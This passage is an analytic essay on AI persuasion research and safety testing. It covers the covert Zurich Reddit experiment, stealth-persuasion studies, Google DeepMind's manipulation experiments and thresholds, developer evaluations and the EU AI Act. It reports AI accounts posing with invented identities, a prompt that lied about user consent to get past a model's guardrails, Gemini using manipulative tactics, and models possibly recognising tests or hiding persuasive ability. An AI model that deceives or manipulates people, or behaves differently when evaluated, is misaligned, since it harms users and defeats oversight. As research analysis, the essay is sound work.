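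The AI also lied about who it was. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which it posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic past, none of which a language model has. Some of the AI's success may have come from invented experience rather than better arguments, and the experiment can't separate the two.

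### How the experiment came out

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, then told the community on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal demands.

The summary states that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the committee had serious reservations. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the team applied in April 2024 to run four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the forum study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This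 advice was not binding, and the team broke the forum's rules and told nobody about the study until the end. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, the team also never submitted the switch to personalised replies for approval.

The prompt for guessing users' characteristics contained another falsehood. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it stated that users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The team probably included this to stop the model's guardrails from interfering, which would mean they had anticipated the ethical objection and lied to the model to avoid it.

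The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication. It argued that the project yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", in a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. After the public reaction, the team apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

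### Whether the team was justified

The team's defence deserves serious consideration. Paid participants know that someone is studying them, so laboratory experiments can't show how people react to AI in ordinary life. Anyone who wanted to manipulate a forum could do what the team did, and wouldn't check the comments for harm or report the results. The team also picked a forum where people ask strangers to change their minds. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

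The university's claim that the risk was minimal also has some merit. People on Reddit regularly meet strangers who lie about their lives, so one more invented story adds little risk to a single reader. The information scientist Casey Fiesler disagreed, and called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". But much of the harm that critics described fell on the forum as a whole. Members came to r/ChangeMyView expecting to argue with people, and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether they could still trust that they were doing so. Jaidka and Ahmed note that research ethics focuses on individual consent, which can miss damage to a community.

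Asking for arguments also does not mean agreeing to hear them from a machine that pretends to be a rape survivor. The team could have tested AI arguments without inventing personal histories. Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, so profiling people from their post histories without permission produced no detectable gain.

The bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou told The Washington Post (2025) that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, though informed consent protects people's autonomy. An important subject could justify some deception only if the results were good enough to be useful. An experiment that compares AI replies with whatever humans happened to write has much less value than one that randomly assigns posts to get AI or human replies. The team's weak design is therefore an ethical problem as well as a scientific one.

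The moderators also denied that the study was needed. In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they point out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. This comparison is only partly fair, because old discussions can't show how members would respond to an AI in a live debate. The team reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote the comments, which is worrying if other people are running such accounts. However, Reddit told Research Live that its own systems had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

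Whether to publish was a separate question. The Decoder reports that the moderators feared publication would encourage others to experiment on online communities. But withholding the results gave nothing back to the people who had unwittingly taken part. Releasing the comments was a reasonable compromise, since researchers like Jaidka and Ahmed could study the AI's tactics while the original team gained no publication.

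### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The closest precedent is a Facebook experiment that caused a similar outcry in 2014. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some with negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

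Facebook argued that users had consented by accepting its data use policy, which did not mention research until months after the experiment. Cornell University's review board decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. Kramer wrote that the benefits may not have justified all the anxiety.

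Facebook's experiment affected far more people than the Zurich team's, but Facebook told them nothing false. Every post came from a real friend or page, and the feed already hid most posts. The Zurich team lied repeatedly and broke the rules of a platform it didn't own. However, it told the moderators what it had done before seeking publication, whereas most of Facebook's users could learn about the company's experiment only from the news.

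Oversight depended most on who owned the platform. A company can change what users see on its own platform without asking a university committee or a moderator. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemns the Zurich study and warns that it could also lead companies to restrict outside researchers. Companies did this after earlier scandals, citing fears of unethical research, while continuing to experiment on their own users. If that happens again, company researchers, who have the least supervision, will be the best placed to test covert AI persuasion.

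### Covert persuasion with consent

The Zurich team said that prior consent was impractical, but a later experiment suggests that researchers can study covert persuasion with at least general consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), registered voters in three American states agreed to use a new chatbot for about three months. The consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information but did not identify the topic.

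After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

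Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (interval from about zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The main obstacle was finding conversations where basic income could be raised. After five weeks, it had come up with only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. Greater exposure didn't seem to help much either. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views changed no more. Users in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as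 slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is the best evidence so far on what would happen if a company secretly told its assistant to promote a view. It suggests that passing remarks from a dominant assistant would persuade people far less than an experiment with full conversations implies. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train its model to be more persuasive, or have it argue more forcefully at a greater risk of detection. Participants also knew that they might meet persuasive information, which may have made them warier. Because the effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

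The study also doesn't fully rebut the Zurich team's defense. Velez and colleagues could ask for consent because they had built their own chatbot and recruited its users, but nobody can get consent in advance from everyone who will post on a public forum. A forum could instead announce that some comments over the next six months would come from researchers' AI accounts, and let members opt out. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView would probably have refused even this, since they said they could not accept anyone manipulating members, but a community's likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

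### Other ways round the difficulty

General consent is the most common solution in laboratory experiments too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the AI's instructions authorised it to lie and stated that users had signed a waiver acknowledging possible deception and would be fully debriefed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues obtained informed consent for their contest between AI and experts without revealing who or what each participant was talking to. They didn't ask participants to guess either, because most had several conversations and the question could have influenced the later ones. This kind of consent respects people's choices better than secrecy does, but participants can't learn from it how large the risk is. Those who sign up may also be less worried about deception than those who decline.

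Researchers can also choose participants or outcomes that limit the damage. Recruiting only undecided people, as Costello and colleagues did, avoids strengthening committed believers' convictions, but it isn't obviously the safest choice. A sceptic who moves from 5 to 20 still thinks the theory is probably false, whereas an undecided person who moves from 60 to 75 is now close to believing it. Asking people to write social media posts without publishing them protects potential readers, but it measures only what people say they would share.

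Instilling false beliefs in participants is easier to justify when the beliefs are about unimportant things. Liu and colleagues used quiz questions, and afterwards they revealed the correct answers and whether each persuader had been a human or an AI. The debriefing was incomplete because the quiz included forecasts of events that had not happened yet. For *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers at the University of Amsterdam invented a city with a flood barrier and instructed an AI to argue that experts had exaggerated the danger. They told participants that the scenario was fictional but not that the AI had instructions to take a side, and they held no debriefing because no real belief was at stake. An invented scenario is a sensible way to study trust in an AI, but it can't show how people defend beliefs that matter to them, and participants could still come to believe that experts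 exaggerate the danger of real floods.

Most of the objection to testing persuasion on people disappears when the aim is to move them towards the truth or a good cause. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an experiment that could look for lasting effects because participants' new beliefs didn't need to be corrected afterwards. In the contest over charitable donations, the worst outcome was that someone gave up part of a £1 bonus. Such experiments provide good evidence about persuasive skill in general, but to apply their results to conspiracy theories, researchers have to assume that false beliefs take hold and persist in the same way as true ones, which is in doubt.

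Researchers could test part of that assumption with a delayed correction. After people gave general consent to hear falsehoods, an AI could convince them of something trivial, such as an invented story about the origin of the fork. Half would learn the truth the same day and the rest a month later, after a second survey. The second group's answers would show how quickly a false belief fades when nobody corrects it. A conspiracy theory might fade at a different rate, perhaps more slowly because it changes how people interpret what they hear.

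For beliefs that could ruin someone's life, even a short delay would be unacceptable. Researchers must therefore either simulate the participants or study people whom chatbots have already misled, as Moore and colleagues did with chat logs. Studying existing cases causes no new false beliefs, but it provides no comparison group.

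## How AI developers and regulators test for harmful manipulation

Before releasing a model, a company can't ethically test whether it would give people lasting, seriously harmful false beliefs. Developers and researchers instead use three safer kinds of test. They check whether a model tries to persuade people of harmful things when asked, whether it can sway another AI model playing a person, and whether it can change real people's minds about something less dangerous. The first two are cheap enough to run on every new model, but only the third measures an effect on people.

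### Whether a model will try

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI introduced in 2025, tests whether an AI model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The researchers instruct one model to persuade a second, which plays a user, and a third judges whether the first tried. The topics range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts.

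According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion on nearly all controversial and conspiratorial topics in August 2025. They tried less often when the topic was unambiguously harmful. In a later retest, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved, while Google's had worsened.

Measuring whether a model attempts harmful persuasion is useful because a refusal protects people however persuasive the model would have been, and because the test doesn't expose anyone to the arguments. But models that always try get the same score regardless of how persuasive they are. The results also depend on the topic. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted the theory when told to, so Claude's improvement on extreme topics doesn't seem to have extended to ordinary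 conspiracy theories. A company might train its model not to recruit terrorists but still let it argue that NASA faked the moon landings.

Test results also depend on the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an automated audit in which Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios, compared with 33% for Grok 4.1. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated more often than Grok 4.1, at 32% compared with 20%. xAI attributes this to Grok 4.20 following system prompts better. The audit covered misuse in general, but the result is a bad sign for persuasion because anyone running an influence operation would write their own system prompt.

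A model can also strengthen a false belief without being asked to persuade anyone. To test for this, xAI takes a real question, such as what the model thinks of UFO sightings, and writes one version from a user who believes in aliens and another from a user who doesn't. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of such pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. In a separate test, users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, and the share of answers that changed as a result fell from 7% for Grok 4 to 4% for Grok 4.20.

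### Tests on simulated people

The second kind of test copies a persuasion experiment but replaces the participant with an AI model. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight, on topics too dangerous to test on people. But the change in opinion is only a model's imitation of how a person would react. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, so simulated people may be persuaded more easily than real ones.

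Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had real and simulated people talk with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy. They gave each simulated person high or low expertise and high or low resistance to persuasion. Another AI model then counted how many of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic.

| Gemini's instructions | Replies to real people with a manipulative tactic | Replies to simulated people with a manipulative tactic |
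|---|---|---|
| Persuade, using manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Persuade, with no mention of such tactics | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the person decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

Gemini used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because the two groups behave differently in conversation. Another possible reason is that the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would see its replies. The simulation ranked the instructions correctly by how often they led to manipulation, but it greatly overestimated how often Gemini would manipulate real people.

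xAI tests manipulation with MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI developed. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword, without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for Grok 4. Because it did so badly at such a simple game, xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities posed no significant risk.

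This inference is weak because a model can be bad at tricking someone into saying "umbrella" but good at making a false claim seem well supported, which takes a different skill. Grok 4, for example, won only 13% of its games but raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on real people

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest manipulation test that an AI developer has published, with nine experiments and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In each country, the experiments covered public policy, finance and health. One group of participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For a second group, Gemini had the hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive anyone or invent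 misinformation. A third group read cards that favoured one side and didn't talk with an AI.

The policy experiments covered three policies per country, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. Afterwards, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to invest a real bonus of about £1 in the same way, believing it might double or halve. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that often caused grogginess and a slower one with few side effects. They could then give up some of their bonus for a short trial.

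The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented. A debriefing at the end explained this, and participants had to pass a quiz on it.

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, but they also publish the underlying counts, which are easier to interpret as percentages. In this table, "changed sides" means the share of people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, among those who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

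| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

With the manipulative AI, 49% of people changed sides on policy, about 1.6 times the 31% who did so with the cards. The odds ratio is larger, at 2.1, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of changing sides were about 0.96 with the AI and 0.46 with the cards.

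The AI was most effective in finance, perhaps because nobody had a prior loyalty to an invented fund and a conversation helped people understand the technical details. Large effects on such a choice are less alarming than the same effects on a political or religious belief. The finance result for behaviour is also ambiguous. People invested the bonus in their own final plan, so the AI may have increased investment by making them more confident rather than more obedient.

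In health, the AI given only a goal did no better than the cards at getting people to change sides, and did worse at strengthening the views of people who already agreed. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, describes the AI as least effective on health. But the health result doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the policy chatbot. Its guardrails may have made it stick closely to the information it was given. The cards were also unusually persuasive in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

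Changes in belief did not always lead to action. On policy, the AI persuaded more people to sign a petition than the cards did (40% and 39%, compared with 34%), but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. On health, the AI did not significantly change what people did. This fits earlier evidence that opinions shift more easily than behaviour.

Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed statistically significant differences, while most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the results of a test in one country may not apply in another.

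That advice is sensible, but these comparisons pooled people who talked with the AI and people who only read cards, so they don't show whether Gemini was more persuasive in India than elsewhere. Indian participants behaved differently overall, which could be because they were more willing to donate or because they discussed different policies.

### Propensity and efficacy

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how much its conversations change people. If the two rose and fell together, a developer could count tactics in transcripts and skip the expensive experiments on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested this by looking for eight tactics:

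- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- vilifying an outside group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In conversations about policy, explicit instructions to manipulate made Gemini use manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The instructions did raise the share of people who changed sides on health, from 41% to 55%, and the share who strengthened their existing preference in finance, from 42% to 49%. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well it persuades. However, they counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much the instructions changed Gemini's behaviour on health and finance.

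Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it vilified a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. But the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and Gemini may have turned to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. They also tested many combinations of tactics and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links could be due to chance.

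The counts are uncertain because people disagree about what is manipulative. The AI judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. Experts agreed with it only slightly more than chance would predict (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though they agreed even less with ordinary people. A warning that refusing a vaccine could endanger a child might be an appeal to fear or a relevant fact, depending on how large the risk is. If the judge often misclassifies such sentences, any real link between tactics and persuasion would look weaker than it is.

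Measuring only efficacy would still be a mistake, since a tactic that fails on average might work on someone who is lonely or ill. But a developer that trained its model to stop using guilt and fear could not assume the model had become less persuasive, because its effect may come mostly from choosing which facts to present, which was not among the eight tactics.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

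Google DeepMind's safety policy is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe, large-scale harm could reasonably result. The current version of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), still calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

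Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first public release. It compares the results with an "alert threshold", which is set below the critical level to leave a margin of safety. If the model crosses this threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. If the model reaches the critical level, the company must develop safeguards, such as monitoring and training the model to refuse, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before release. The company also recommends protecting the model from theft, though less strictly than models that can automate AI research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

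A model that reaches the level can therefore still be released. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it can consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding one of two similar models may prevent little harm. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one effectively sets the standard for the rest.

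Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model had not reached the critical level for harmful manipulation or come near the alert threshold. This finding relied mainly on an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than information cards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to manipulate and when told only to help someone decide. Outside testers also sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and rarely got an overtly harmful response.

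The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiment was small. At most 421 people talked with each model, and each measure of belief applied to only about half of them. With some 210 people per model and about half of them changing their minds, a difference would need to reach roughly 10 percentage points to be statistically significant:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 210) ≈ 0.10.

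Each new model could be several points more persuasive than the last without the test detecting the increase. A fixed alert threshold would protect against this, but the company has not published a number for it.

The experiment also didn't ask Gemini to argue for anything known to be false. When Costello and colleagues did, Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracy theories. A model can therefore pass this test and still be good at spreading conspiracy theories. This doesn't contradict the verdict, since a shift of 16 points among people who were already unsure is far from severe harm on a large scale.

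In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a newer model. The report gives harmful manipulation its own section and again includes tests by outsiders. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none on manipulation, so Google DeepMind probably did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level for manipulation.

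### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded persuasion risk from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would address the problem through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The revised framework set thresholds only for risks that met several conditions, including being measurable and severe. Its examples of severe harm were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

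Persuasion fits those conditions badly, because its harms are spread over many people and hard to trace to a model. But the change replaced a test before release with measures that mostly work afterwards. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Later experiments support his point about persuasiveness, though they don't show that the old thresholds would have stopped anything. OpenAI's critical level applied only to a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and no tested model comes close to that.

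In 2026 OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in its new Frontier Governance Framework. It may have done so more because it had signed a European code that requires it to assess this risk than because it had changed its mind.

In a 2024 Anthropic study, people found arguments written by the company's Claude 3 Opus model about as persuasive as arguments written by humans. Later that year, Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. xAI does test for manipulation as a dangerous capability, and describes the danger as models that are "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans". But the only test of this ability in its report on Grok 4.20 is MakeMeSay, a game with no human participants.

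A company's formal thresholds are a poor guide to how its models behave. Google had a threshold for manipulation when it released Gemini 3 Pro, but the model usually promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. OpenAI had dropped its threshold, yet GPT-5.2 mostly resisted. The difference probably comes from how the companies trained their models to respond to such requests. Google's threshold measures how persuasive a model is when it cooperates, so a model that promotes any theory on request could still satisfy it.

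### The European Union's rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including two kinds of manipulation. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. In both cases, the ban applies only if the practice distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the rules on penalties followed on August 2. A company that violates the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

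Suppose a chatbot invents laboratory results to convince a man that aircraft are poisoning the air. The ban probably doesn't apply if he only believes the claim, because his behaviour hasn't changed. It might apply if he spends his savings on air filters, because the Act counts serious financial loss as harm. A regulator would still have to show that the system used a deceptive technique and that this led to his decision, but not that the company intended to distort his behaviour.

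Akbulut and colleagues point out that this definition is hard to test before release because it depends mainly on outcomes. Researchers can't cause significant harm to find out whether a model is capable of it. The team therefore measured small changes in belief and behaviour, along with manipulative tactics that may harm people's reasoning even when they fail. Poor results on both measures wouldn't prove that a model breaks the law, and good results wouldn't rule it out, since someone could still use the model to target vulnerable people.

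The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models are better suited to testing before release. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. For models released before the rules took effect, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm.

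A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions, so it covers both an AI that slightly sways millions of voters and one that persuades a single minister. The Code has evidently influenced companies' policies, since METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces a developer's framework that uses the same four risks as its main categories.

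The Code requires signatories to define the level of risk they would find unacceptable, but it doesn't set a maximum persuasive effect or a minimum number of test participants. One signatory could therefore run experiments on thousands of people, while another could rely on simulations and argue that these were enough. The Commission can ask for more evidence, so the requirements may become stricter in practice than those in the Code's text.

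### Whether any threshold could detect superhuman persuasion

None of these thresholds is based directly on whether a model is more persuasive than humans. Google DeepMind compares its models with cards and with earlier models, xAI uses a game between two AIs, and the EU's rules depend on harm. An AI could therefore become more persuasive than any human without crossing a published threshold. By May 2026, AI systems had already been more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations about policy, and no developer's framework treats that as a reason to delay a release.

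A developer could directly test whether a new model is more persuasive than human experts by reusing the human results from the contest between AI and experts. It would have the model discuss the same ten policies with new participants, measure the effect against a new control group, and compare it with the 9.7 points that the best-prepared debaters achieved. This would take days, whereas the contest took more than seven months, largely because the researchers had to recruit and train people. Public opinion on those policies might have changed since the contest, so researchers would need to repeat some of the human conversations occasionally.

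A persuader that could change most people's minds about something they cared about would be easier to notice, because an effect that large would show up even in a small experiment, provided the experiment tested firmly held beliefs. Gemini got 65% of the people who had preferred the other fund to switch, so a test on invented products can produce a large effect without exceptional persuasive ability. King says Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs and plans to study audio, video and AI agents as well.

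Pre-release tests are much less likely to detect gradual influence. The experiments in all three countries required at least five exchanges with an unfamiliar AI, whereas someone may talk with an AI companion every day for a year. Few companies would delay a release for a year to test for this. They could instead release the model to a limited group who had agreed to regular surveys, and expand access only if those users' beliefs did not drift towards views its answers tended to favour. This would not detect changes made later by an operator who gave the model a hidden goal or trained it to be more persuasive.

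A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9% of cases, and xAI notes that the model could have suspected this at other times without saying so. Nobody has shown a model deliberately hiding its persuasive ability, but one that did would get the same results as a model that wasn't very persuasive, even in a test with more participants.
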